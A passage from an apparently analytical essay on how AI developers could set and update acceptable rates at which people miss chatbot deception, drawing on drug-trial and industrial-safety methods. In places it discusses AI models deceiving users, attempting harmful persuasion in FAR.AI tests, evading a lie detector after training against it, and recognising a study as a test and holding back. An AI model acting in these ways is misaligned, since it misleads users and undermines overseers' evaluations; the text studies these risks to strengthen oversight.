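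Cases that are hard for everyone create such a correlation, as in the capture-recapture example. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of easy deceptions and 70% of hard ones, and half of all deceptions are hard. Each reviewer still misses 40% overall, but adding reviewers helps much less than it would if their misses were unrelated.

| Number of reviewers | All miss, if misses are unrelated | All miss, with half easy and half hard cases |
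|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6% | 17% |
| 4 | 3% | 12% |
| 5 | 1% | 8% |

The company would need five reviewers instead of three to catch at least 90% of deceptive answers. If one flag were enough to stop an answer, and each reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of honest answers independently of the others, five reviewers would stop about 23% of honest answers.

An AI reviewer might help if it misses different cases from people. *Can You Trust What You See?* examines whether people and AI models fail independently enough for the two together to beat either alone. Testing the whole team together avoids having to estimate how correlated their misses are. If each of 29 representative planted cases is caught by at least one reviewer, the result supports a 90% catch rate for the team.

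## What miss rate could be accepted

The limits used in the safety cases above, such as a 90% catch rate for reviewers, were examples that nobody had derived from an estimate of harm. A developer could derive a limit on the miss rate from the amount of harm it would tolerate. It could instead compare its model with human deceivers or with tools people already have, or keep reducing misses until further reduction would cost far too much. These methods can give very different limits for the same model.

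### From tolerated harm to a miss rate

Suppose a chatbot has N consequential conversations a month, meaning conversations in which the user may act on its answer about something important, such as money or health. A share p of them are deceptive, users miss a share m of the deceptions, and each undetected deception has a chance h of doing serious harm. The expected number of serious harms is N × p × m × h. If the developer tolerates at most T harms a month, the highest acceptable miss rate is given by:

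m ≤ T / (N × p × h)

Take invented figures of 10 million conversations a month, one deceptive conversation in 100,000, a one in ten chance of harm and one tolerated harm a month:

m ≤ 1 / (10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.1) = 1 / 10 = 10%

The model would deceive users in 100 conversations a month. At the highest acceptable miss rate, 10%, users would miss 10 of those deceptions, and on average one of the 10 would do serious harm. A miss rate of 45% would lead to an average of 4.5 serious harms a month. If the model deceived users twice as often, the highest acceptable miss rate would fall to 5%.

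Ordinary users would probably miss far more than 10% of deceptions. The 92% miss rate estimated earlier from the RogueAI games would mean 9.2 harms a month. To stay within the limit with such users, the developer would have to cut deception to about one conversation in 920,000, which may be easier than teaching millions of people to notice it.

The formula assumes that a deception does no harm once the user has noticed it, but people sometimes go along with a deception they have noticed. If 2% of detected deceptions still did serious harm, 100 deceptions a month would cause two serious harms even if users caught every one, so no miss rate would be low enough.

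It also assumes that the deceptions people miss are no more dangerous than the ones they catch. Suppose half of the deceptions have a 19% chance of doing harm and users miss 18% of them, while the other half have a 1% chance and users miss 2%. The average miss rate and the average chance of harm are both still 10%, but the expected number of harms rises from one a month to about 1.7. A developer should therefore test the most dangerous kinds of deception separately.

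Choosing T also means deciding whether the tolerated number of harms should grow with traffic. If the chatbot's traffic rises to 100 million conversations a month and T stays at one, the limit on the miss rate falls to 1%. If the developer instead tolerates one harm per 10 million conversations, the limit stays at 10% but the tolerated number of harms rises to ten a month. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes both kinds of limit in other industries. US aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours, so the tolerated total grows with air traffic. Nuclear regulators set limits per reactor-year.

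Many regulators also treat one large accident as worse than many small ones. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the tolerated probability of an accident falls by a factor of 100 when the number of deaths rises by a factor of ten. The formula above gives 100 people deceived by the same lie on the same day the same weight as 100 unrelated cases. A model can easily repeat a lie to everyone who asks the same question, so a developer might want a much lower T for that kind of harm.

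### The price of a low miss rate

Users could meet the 10% limit by becoming more suspicious, but they would then reject more honest answers. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, they would catch 90 deceptive conversations a month and wrongly flag about 500,000 honest ones, so only about one flag in 5,600 would be right.

Many false alarms do little harm, such as when a user spends a few minutes checking a true claim, but others are dangerous, such as when a patient ignores a correct warning about mixing two medicines. In this example, catching 90 deceptions prevents nine serious harms. If more than one false alarm in about 56,000 led to a serious harm, users' suspicion would cause more serious harms than it prevented.

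A limit on misses therefore needs to be paired with a limit on false alarms. Missing 10% of deceptions with a false-alarm rate of 5% requires a d′ of about 2.9, compared with 0.24 for the RogueAI players. The two coders in the *AI Watchdog* study had a d′ of about 3.2, so trained people may be able to meet both limits on easy material. But if staff had to investigate every flag and could handle only 1,000 false alarms a month, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. Missing only 10% of deceptions would then require a d′ of about 5.0, and judges as good as those coders would miss about 70%.

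### Whether the estimates can support a number

Researchers can measure m in an experiment, but nobody has a reliable figure for p or h. To show with 95% confidence that a model deceives in fewer than one conversation in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 conversations without any deception. It would also need someone who could recognise deception to check them, and that ability is in doubt. Estimating h is harder still, because researchers can't ethically let people come to serious harm to find out how often it happens.

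The table shows how the limit changes with these two estimates, with 10 million conversations and one tolerated harm a month.

| Deceptive conversations (p) | Chance of serious harm (h) | Highest acceptable miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

If the acceptable miss rate were 100%, the developer could release the model even if nobody ever noticed its deceptions. A company that wanted this result would only have to lower its estimate of p from one in 100,000 to one in a million, and outsiders would struggle to prove the new estimate wrong.

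Koessler and colleagues discuss this problem for AI risks in general. They distinguish a capability threshold from a risk threshold, which directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Risk thresholds concern what society cares about and let a company compare different dangers in the same units. They also make a company decide how much risk is acceptable before it sees the estimate. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a company has a reason to make them low. As long as the estimates are poor, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

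Other researchers want developers to commit to numbers sooner. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance, and called on it to state the most risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that thresholds tied to measurable probabilities would be easier to test and defend.

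*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that risk scores can mislead by hiding uncertainty and creating a false sense of precision. It also reports disagreement over whether harms such as deception can be described in risk management terms at all. Some researchers have proposed thresholds for these harms, while others see serious conceptual and practical obstacles.

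The uncertainty is a good reason not to base a release decision solely on a calculated limit of 10%. It is a weaker reason to skip the calculation, because a company that releases a model without one still accepts some harm but hasn't said how much. The calculation also shows which estimate matters most. If the limit moves from 0.2% to 100% within the plausible range of p and h, the company would learn more from measuring how often its model deceives than from a larger study of misses.

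Koessler and colleagues suggest ways to use a risk threshold without making it an automatic veto. A company that crosses it could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to commission further outside tests. They also suggest having different assessors estimate different steps on the way to harm, to discourage convenient estimates. For deception, one group could estimate p and another h, without either knowing what result the company needs.

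### Comparison with human deceivers

A developer could avoid estimating p and h by requiring that its model's deception be no harder to detect than a human adviser's or colleague's. To test this, it would randomly assign participants to deal with a person or the AI, have both deceive in the same share of cases, and compare how often participants noticed the deception.

Medical researchers use a similar design, called a non-inferiority trial, when it would be unethical to give patients a placebo. They compare a new drug with an established one and have to rule out that the new drug is worse by more than a margin chosen in advance, as in the comparison of two AI models described earlier. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* describes a trial with a margin of 15 percentage points.

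The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to choose the margin in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). Researchers first use earlier trials to estimate M1, the established drug's entire benefit over a placebo. A new drug that is worse than the established one by less than M1 still has some effect. Researchers usually choose a smaller margin, M2, so that the new drug keeps a worthwhile part of the benefit, typically at least half.

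In a deception test, the "benefit" is people's ability to catch human liars more often than they would by guessing. Bond and DePaulo's judges caught 47% of lies and wrongly flagged 39% of truths. Someone who flagged 39% of statements at random would also catch 39% of lies, so the judges' skill added eight percentage points. Preserving half of that benefit gives a margin of four points, so people would have to catch at least 43% of the AI's lies at the same false-alarm rate. If people were equally good at catching human and AI lies, a trial would need about 2,400 participants per group, each judging one deceptive case, for an 80% chance of ruling out a four-point shortfall. Additional participants would have to judge honest cases.

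The size of the margin depends on the scale. The judges' catch rate of 47% and false-alarm rate of 39% imply a d′ of about 0.20, a little below Bond and DePaulo's average of 0.24 across studies. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, judges with a d′ of 0.20 would catch about 7.5% of lies. That is 2.5 points better than guessing, and half of that advantage is about 1.2 points. *Interpretation of active-control randomised trials* notes that drug researchers also have to choose a scale and calls the standard one arbitrary for some outcomes. A margin in d′ would at least stay the same however suspicious the judges were. Half of 0.20 is 0.10, which corresponds to a miss rate of about 94% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

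A model could therefore pass this comparison even if people miss 94% of its deceptions. In the example above, that would mean 9.4 serious harms a month, when the developer tolerates one. Requiring a model to be no harder to catch than a person is a very weak requirement where people hardly ever catch one another.

The FDA describes a related problem with drugs. If the established drug had no effect in a particular trial, matching it is no evidence that the new drug works. Researchers say a trial has assay sensitivity if it could have revealed a real difference. In most trials, careless work makes it harder for a company to get the result it wants, but in a non-inferiority trial it can make it easier. In a deception study, participants who click at random will catch people and AI equally often, so the AI will appear no worse. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority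 and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) calls adding a placebo group scientifically preferable, because it shows directly whether the established drug worked. A deception study could include crude lies that attentive people ought to catch. If participants missed those too, the researchers should discard the comparison.

The comparison is more useful where people are good at catching human deception, but choosing the margin then takes more care. *Transitioning to active-controlled trials to evaluate cardiovascular safety and efficacy of medications* gives the example of ximelagatran, which researchers tested against the blood thinner warfarin. Warfarin works so well that a margin equal to its whole benefit would have allowed the new drug a risk up to 1.9 times as high. Suppose pharmacists catch 80% of false claims by human sales representatives and wrongly flag 10% of true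 ones. Their skill adds 70 points, so preserving half of it would allow a model whose false claims they catch only 45% of the time, which few hospitals would consider good enough.

Companies could also manipulate the margin or the choice of human liars to compare the model with. *Through the looking glass* describes investigators who work out the largest trial they can afford and justify the margin afterwards. An AI developer could do the same, or hire exceptionally skilled liars so that its model seemed easy to catch by comparison.

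How often deception occurs also matters. If a human adviser deceived one client in 1,000 and the miss rate was 92%, then 92 out of 100,000 clients would be deceived without noticing. An AI that deceived one client in 100,000 and was never caught would deceive only one of them, but it could fail a comparison based on miss rates because its own would be 100%. A fair comparison would use the deception rate multiplied by the miss rate for both the human and the AI.

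### Comparison with existing tools

Marginal risk is the risk with a new model minus the risk in a baseline situation. For fraud, the baseline might be what a criminal can already achieve with a search engine, bulk email and copied templates. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) recommends measuring this with three groups: people working with ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. It divides the performance of people with AI by that of people without it. If fraudulent messages deceive 4% of volunteers when people write them alone and 6% when people write them with a model's help, the ratio is 1.5.

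Ratios can hide the size of a problem. Koessler and colleagues prefer absolute increases, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If a model raises one scam's success rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, the ratio is 3, but only two more people per 1,000 fall for it. If it raises another's from 30% to 45%, the ratio is only 1.5, but 150 more people per 1,000 fall for it.

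Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm about a model, so studies should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. For a 95% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 50% to 60%, a developer would need about 640 people per group, compared with about 385 for the more usual 80% chance.

The measured increase in risk depends on the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes fixed historical standards from assessments of the risk that a new model adds. Suppose scam messages deceived 5% of people with the tools of 2023, 15% with the best model now available and 16% with a new one. The new model adds 11 percentage points compared with 2023 but only one compared with the current best model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk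 Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. If each new model is compared only with current models, small increases can accumulate over successive releases.

The baseline also depends on who uses the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that AI can produce propaganda but can't supply a trusted audience. A government with its own television channels may therefore gain more from persuasive text than a lone activist would, even if the activist's writing improves more.

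Google may conclude that a model adds little risk if an equally capable rival has weaker safeguards. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of 13 organisations with safety frameworks referred to such comparisons. The researchers object that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because another airline had caused more deaths.

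The reasoning is more convincing for fraud than for ordinary advice. A criminal will use whichever model works best, so a second model with the same abilities may add few victims. But if a company brings its chatbot to people who weren't using one, every harmful deception is additional. With 10 million new conversations a month, the earlier values of p and h, and a miss rate of 80%, there would be eight more serious harms a month, even if a rival's chatbot had the same miss rate. The company would also have to measure the rival's miss rate by running a human study on the rival's model and trying as hard to make it deceive well as it did with its own.

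### As low as reasonably practicable

A fixed limit gives a developer no reason to improve once it has met the limit. A developer with a miss rate of 9% and a limit of 10% could ignore a cheap safeguard that would reduce the rate to 4%. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, avoids this by combining limits with a duty to keep reducing risk.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. It rules out unacceptable risks whatever their benefits, barring exceptional circumstances. Broadly acceptable risks usually need no further action. Risks in between are tolerable only if the company has made them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

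HSE's guideline for the highest tolerable yearly risk of death is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers. For both groups, a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. To apply these figures to the earlier example, suppose that every serious harm is a death and that a million people share the 10 million monthly conversations equally.

| Yearly risk of death for a user | HSE's region | Miss rate in the example |
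|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable | Above 83% |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000 | Tolerable if ALARP | 0.8% to 83% |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable | Below 0.8% |

A miss rate of 92% would be unacceptable, but almost any improvement on it would put the chatbot in the tolerable region. The limits then matter less than the duty to keep reducing the risk. HSE writes that the limits "rarely bite", because most British industries do much better than they require and public concern often determines first whether a risk is acceptable. It also presents the figures as guidelines for deaths only, so they can't be applied directly to lost savings or a changed vote. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how industry uses such targets.

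"Reasonably practicable" comes from British law. In 1949, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it required was grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

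Suppose a safeguard reduces a chatbot's miss rate from 45% to 35%, which in the example prevents one serious harm a month. If society values preventing that harm at £200,000 and the safeguard costs £300,000, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the company would probably still have to adopt it, because a cost 1.5 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The costs should include false alarms, since HSE counts lost convenience for consumers as a cost.

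HSE has no formula for gross disproportion. It usually asks whether a company follows recognised good practice, which it settles through discussion with employers, unions and others. AI developers have no recognised good practice yet for helping people notice deception, so they would have to argue each case from the beginning. Koessler and colleagues report that critics call ALARP vague and say it can stifle innovation. The vagueness would matter more if a company judged its own safeguards than if it had to convince an inspector.

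### Deception that does no harm

Suppose a chatbot persuades a patient to take a medicine by falsely telling her it has no side effects. She has none and recovers. The formula counts this as no harm. Many people would still say the chatbot wronged her, because the decision was hers and it deprived her of the information she needed to make it.

If every undetected deception is a wrong, the developer should drop h from the formula and decide how many such wrongs it would tolerate. With 100 deceptive conversations a month and one tolerated wrong a month, the limit on the miss rate falls from 10% to 1%. One could also argue that trying to deceive someone is wrong even if she notices. The miss rate would then not affect the number of wrongs, and the developer should instead limit how often its model tries to deceive.

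Someone who cares only about consequences could reply that the patient lost nothing, and that resources spent preventing harmless lies could have prevented harmful ones. That reply is less convincing for a product with millions of users, because the developer can't know in advance which lies will be harmless. Some deception is acceptable because people have agreed to it, as when they play a bargaining game against a chatbot, so such conversations should not count towards p.

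HSE describes a similar conflict in how regulators decide. Some start from each person's right to a certain level of protection, while others weigh costs against benefits. HSE notes that weighing costs and benefits sets no upper limit on risk and leaves out the view that some hazards are morally unacceptable. But rules based on rights often lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases at disproportionate cost. Requiring zero deception would have the same problem, since no test can prove that a model never deceives anyone.

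HSE's framework uses rights mainly to set the upper limit on risk, and costs and benefits below it. A limit on deception could work the same way, with a maximum miss rate for any group of users that no benefit to others can justify exceeding. The maximum could be lower for some groups, such as children using a chatbot, than for others, such as accountants. US oil and gas facilities already have to meet stricter risk limits for places such as schools and hospitals.

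### Who sets the limit

An AI company profits from releasing a model, while its users and the public bear much of the harm. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set the limit. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not airlines or manufacturers, decides what frequency of catastrophic accidents is acceptable.

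Regulators choosing T have few precedents. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators copy limits from other industries, and some look at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving. Maritime regulators calculated company revenue per death in aviation, using revenue to measure the benefit to society, and applied that ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it leaves out benefits such as scientific discoveries.

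Safety reports on the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, led to a debate in Parliament, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) later based a general guideline on that judgement. The guideline treats the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if such an accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

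Public concern can also lead to rules that the numbers alone would not justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies running adventure activities for young people, although the recorded risk of death was low. A chatbot that deceived a few teenagers into harming themselves might cause a similar reaction, even if its overall miss rate was well within the limit.

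A regulator could not do all of this alone, because companies know how people use their models and governments know more about the criminals who might misuse them. In a workable division, the regulator would set T, an upper limit on the miss rate and a limit on false alarms, after consulting the people who would be affected by both kinds of error. The company would measure its model against those limits, and independent assessors would check the company's estimates of p and h. Even if its miss rate was below the upper limit, the company would have to adopt any safeguard whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

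If no regulator has set a limit, the company has to choose one. It should publish T, p and h before the human study begins, because otherwise it could later adjust any of them until the model passed.

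## How the limit should change as models improve and users adapt

A company that calculates a limit for one model must decide what to do with that limit when the next model arrives. By then, the users and the number of conversations will have changed too. The amount of harm the company tolerates, the miss-rate limit derived from it, and the miss rate measured in tests can also change. A company that adjusts all three at once can make almost any result acceptable.

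### What to fix and what to recalculate

The tolerated harm should stay fixed until whoever set it decides otherwise. It is the amount of harm people are prepared to accept, and a more capable model doesn't change that. If a better model also does more good, that could justify accepting more harm. Evidence of those benefits is a fair reason to reopen the decision, but it doesn't entitle a developer to raise the figure after a disappointing test.

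The developer should recalculate the limit on the miss rate whenever the number of conversations, the frequency of deception or the chance of harm changes. The table starts from the earlier example of one tolerated harm a month and 10 million conversations.

| Change | Highest acceptable miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Twice as many conversations | 5% |
| Model deceives twice as often | 5% |
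| Both of these changes | 2.5% |
| Each undetected deception is three times as likely to do serious harm | 3.3% |
| Model deceives half as often | 20% |

Letting the chatbot send money could triple the chance of harm, even if it deceives no more often and people detect its lies just as well as before.

Developers should be slower to loosen the limit than to tighten it. The 20% in the last row requires evidence that the model deceives in no more than one conversation in 200,000. To get that evidence, they would have to check about 600,000 conversations and find no deception. But a few new incidents might be enough to show that an old estimate was too low.

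A developer also can't assume that each new model will deceive less than the last. In August 2025, FAR.AI tested models' willingness to persuade people of harmful positions, and even the most cautious model tried in roughly a quarter of cases on clearly harmful topics. FAR.AI published a repeat with newer models, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro was much worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between those two Gemini models, the rate rose and fell from one Pro release to the next, with no overall trend.

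Changing how long a model reasons can matter as much as releasing a new model. In FAR.AI's tests, Gemini 3 Pro attempted harmful persuasion in about 90% of cases when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length. If its rate of deception varied by the same ratio, a limit of 10% at the longer setting would have to fall to about 2.8% at the shorter one. FAR.AI instructed the models to attempt this persuasion, so these rates don't estimate how often they deceive people in ordinary use.

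### Testing the old model again

Suppose participants missed 40% of the old model's deceptions last year and miss 44% of the new model's this year. The new model may be harder to catch than this small increase suggests, because users have had a year to learn how chatbots mislead people. The developer can check by testing some of this year's participants with the old model, unchanged.

| | Last year's users miss | This year's users miss |
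|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 32% |
| New model | Not tested | 44% |

This year's users miss the old model's deceptions 8 percentage points less often than last year's users did, but they miss the new model's deceptions 12 points more often than the old model's. The apparent 4-point rise in the miss rate since last year therefore combines a 12-point increase from the new model with an 8-point decrease from users' learning.

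The release decision should depend on the 44%, because that is the share of deception that current users miss. The other figures help the developer plan. If the next model improves by as much again and users learn nothing more, the miss rate will reach 56%. The hospital phishing drills are a reason not to count on users learning more.

Testing both models in the same year also makes the change easier to detect. If each person judged one deceptive case, a study would need about 260 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point difference. It would need about 2,400 per group for the same chance of detecting the 4-point difference between the two years.

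Medical researchers face a similar problem in platform trials, which add new drugs over time and compare them with a shared control group. Some control patients join before a particular drug enters the trial. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* explains that including these earlier patients in the drug's comparison increases the trial's statistical power, but can bias the result and produce false positives if outcomes drift over time. According to *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, this drift can come from changes in standard care, changes in the patients, or outside events such as a pandemic.

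The developer should randomly assign this year's participants to the old or the new model, so that the 12-point difference is a fair comparison. The 8-point figure is less reliable because it compares people from different years. If this year's sample contained more experienced chatbot users, the developer could wrongly conclude that the public had learned to detect deception better.

Participants also need to be new to the test. RogueAI, for example, reveals which chatbot was deceptive as soon as the player decides, and lets the player reread the whole game. Candussio and colleagues consider this feedback central to the game's value as a teaching tool, but it also means that returning players would be a poor guide to what the public has learned.

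The old model has to stay exactly the same, including its instructions and settings. Outside researchers often can't ensure this. FAR.AI found that Google had changed the available version of Gemini 2.5 several times in a year and that some versions were no longer accessible. A developer can keep a copy of the old model and could give outside testers access to it.

Better elicitation can also look like a change in the model. If testers have found more effective prompts since last year, some participants should be tested on the old model with its original prompts and others on the old model with the best current prompts. The difference between the two groups' results measures how much the testers have improved. The developer can then compare the old and new models using equally thorough elicitation for both.

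The 8-point improvement attributed to learning might also come only from users becoming more suspicious. If false alarms rose from 10% to about 14% over the same year, greater suspicion would account for the whole fall in misses from 40% to 32%, with no change in users' sensitivity (d′).

### How small allowances add up

Suppose a developer allows each new model a miss rate up to 3 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. If six releases in a row use the full allowance, every release passes, but the miss rate climbs from 40% to 58%.

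Drug researchers call the equivalent problem "biocreep". It can occur when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of 11 trials. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and in each later trial a new drug had to keep at least half the effect of the current standard drug.

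The problem was rare when each drug worked equally well from one trial to the next. In one scenario, an ineffective drug won approval in 0.6% of the chains. The rate rose to 1.9% when the share of patients who could respond to such drugs fell steadily from 95% to 45% over the chain. With the same decline but different assumptions about how well the new drugs worked, the rate was as high as 16.3%. It was 23% in a scenario where each new drug also tended to be slightly weaker than the current standard. When researchers ignored the uncertainty in earlier results, the rate was as high as 48%.

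Good statistics would therefore prevent much of the erosion in the deception example. In the trial of 3,400 people per model described earlier, a model that really was 3 points worse would have a 5% chance of passing, so six such passes in a row would be almost impossible. Smaller declines are harder to catch, since a model one point worse would pass about half the time. A developer could also adjust a model that failed and keep testing until it passed.

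The risk is greater if the developer sets no margin and accepts any model that is not significantly worse than the last. FAR.AI points out that in Google DeepMind's 610-person trial, the odds of belief change were on average about twice as high with Gemini 3 Pro as with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trial was too small to show whether the difference was real. Google DeepMind also had an alert threshold, so it did not base its release decision on that comparison alone.

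Erosion can occur even with large trials if the public becomes easier to deceive. Suppose people come to trust chatbots so much that they miss 60% of the old model's deceptions instead of 40%. A test of both models with this year's participants would correctly show that a new model with a 61% miss rate is hardly worse than the old one, but it would not reveal that the public has become much easier to deceive.

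The remedy is a fixed reference. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original trials against a placebo. For deception, the equivalent is a limit derived from the tolerated harm and applied to every model, whatever its predecessor scored. A developer without such a limit could at least cap the total increase over the original rate. If no model may exceed the original 40% by more than 3 percentage points, the second release in the example fails at 46%.

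A fixed reference carries forward any error in the study that established it. In Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulation, chains of trials that ended with an ineffective drug tended to begin with an inflated estimate of the first drug's effect. Similarly, if a small first study put the original miss rate at 46% when it was really 40%, every later model would be allowed a miss rate 6 percentage points too high. The developer should therefore make the first study the largest.

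Participants who break a trial's rules can also make two models look alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting a worse drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. In a deception study, participants might secretly ask another AI system to check the chatbot's answers. They would then catch both models' deception about equally often, which would hide a real difference between the models.

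Google compares later versions of a model with the last version that went through a full assessment, so small changes can't add up unnoticed between assessments. But each full assessment changes which version is the reference, so the comparison alone can't prevent gradual erosion over several assessments.

An old model may also stop being a useful reference. After several years, people might catch nearly all its deceptions, leaving no room to measure further learning. The developer could then introduce a second reference model and test the two together before retiring the first. But each replacement adds some error. If the standard error is 2 points per replacement, the combined standard error after six replacements is about 5 points.

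### Buffers and expiry dates

A human study takes weeks to run, and developers now replace or update their models within months, so each result needs an expiry date. The measured miss rate also has to be far enough below the limit to leave room for it to rise before the next result.

With about 2,400 participants, the 95% confidence interval around the new model's 44% would run from 42% to 46%. If the limit is 54%, the developer has a buffer of at least 8 points. That buffer would last two years at the overall rise of 4 points a year, but only eight months at the 12 points a year due to the change in the model alone. The developer should assume the faster rate, because users may stop learning. If a study takes two months, the next one has to begin within six months.

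The same calculation gives an alert threshold. With eight months between results and a possible rise of one point a month, the alert threshold should be 8 points below the limit, at 46%. If the rise could be two points a month, the developer would have to lower the alert threshold to 38% or get results every four months. Google's framework allows for both more frequent testing and adjusted alert thresholds when progress makes its safety buffer inadequate.

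An expiry date should apply even if the developer has not changed the model, because its users and the number of conversations may have changed. Expiry should also have a consequence, such as restricting the model to uses where other safeguards prevent harm until the developer has a new result.

Some changes can't wait for the expiry date. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies to choose trigger points for extra tests, based for example on elapsed time, computing power or how many people have access. These tests can be lighter than a full evaluation. Companies must also reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have good reason to think a framework has become inadequate, for instance after a serious incident with a similar model or a material change in their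 own model's abilities or tendencies.

Twelve months would be too long to rely on the miss rate in the example, because its buffer might last only eight. The developer should also repeat the human study after further training, a change in instructions or reasoning settings, a large rise in use, or the discovery of a prompt that makes the model deceive more convincingly.

The code reduces some duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that has demonstrated the safety of its largest model and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one. FAR.AI's own tests suggest caution in applying this reasoning to miss rates. Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted harmful persuasion almost every time,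 while Gemini 3 Flash attempted it much less often than the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Size predicted behaviour poorly in these tests, and it may predict how well a model deceives just as poorly.

A small panel could provide some warning between full studies. With 100 new participants a month, a measured miss rate of 44% would be accurate to within about 10 points. The developer would probably notice a 20-point rise but not a 4-point one.

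### When adaptation gives a false picture

A person who has received a thousand honest answers has good reason to stop checking. As trust grows, people may miss more deceptions even if the model stays the same. A test that warns participants about deception could hide this change, so to measure growing trust, the developer needs to include a group that receives no warning and repeat the test under the same conditions each year.

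Users could also overcorrect and distrust everything. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, found an extreme case of this among AI judges asked to decide whether people were lying. In one of the 12 experiments, the judges were right about 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths (reported in Higley, 2025, *Can AI tell when someone's lying*).

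Their miss rate was only 14.2%, but their false-alarm rate was 80.5%. That gives a d′ of about 0.21, slightly below the human average of 0.24 in Bond and DePaulo's data. If the public adapted in this way, many models would pass a limit on misses while their users rejected four out of five honest answers.

Changes to a model can make what users have learned useless. In RogueAI, the deceptive chatbot's style made it recognizable, for instance because it hedged and answered with questions. Even always choosing the chatbot with the shorter answers as the deceptive one was right 60.8% of the time, more often than the players were. People could learn these cues and catch more deception. But if a developer then trained the next model to write longer, more confident answers, perhaps only because users prefer them, the cues would disappear even though the model still deceived users.

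Training a model against a lie detector might have the same effect. Candussio and colleagues cite research in which such training could teach a model either to be honest or to evade the detector. If a detector stops flagging a model's answers, the developer still has to check whether the answers have become true.

Results from the frozen model alone can't show whether the 8 points of learning would help users with a model that writes differently, because users may have learned only the old model's style. To find out, researchers could rewrite some of the old model's deceptive answers to remove the familiar cues while keeping the false claims. If the improvement vanished, users would have learned to recognise one model's style. Learning to check facts should last longer, because it doesn't depend on how a false claim is written.

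A fall in the miss rate can also come from a newer model recognising the study as a test and holding back.

### Simulated judges between studies

Markowitz and Levine's experiments are a reason not to replace slow human studies with AI-simulated participants. The experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, to simulate more than 19,000 participants with various personas. Its best accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about friends.

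The AI judges were also too trusting in one setting and too suspicious in another. The study's preprint reports that they believed 71.7% of the statements about friends, but judged more than three-quarters of the people questioned about cheating to be liars. In interviews where human judges had been right more than 70% of the time, the AI did worse than chance, and its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of lies was realistic. A developer can't correct errors in both directions with one fixed adjustment.

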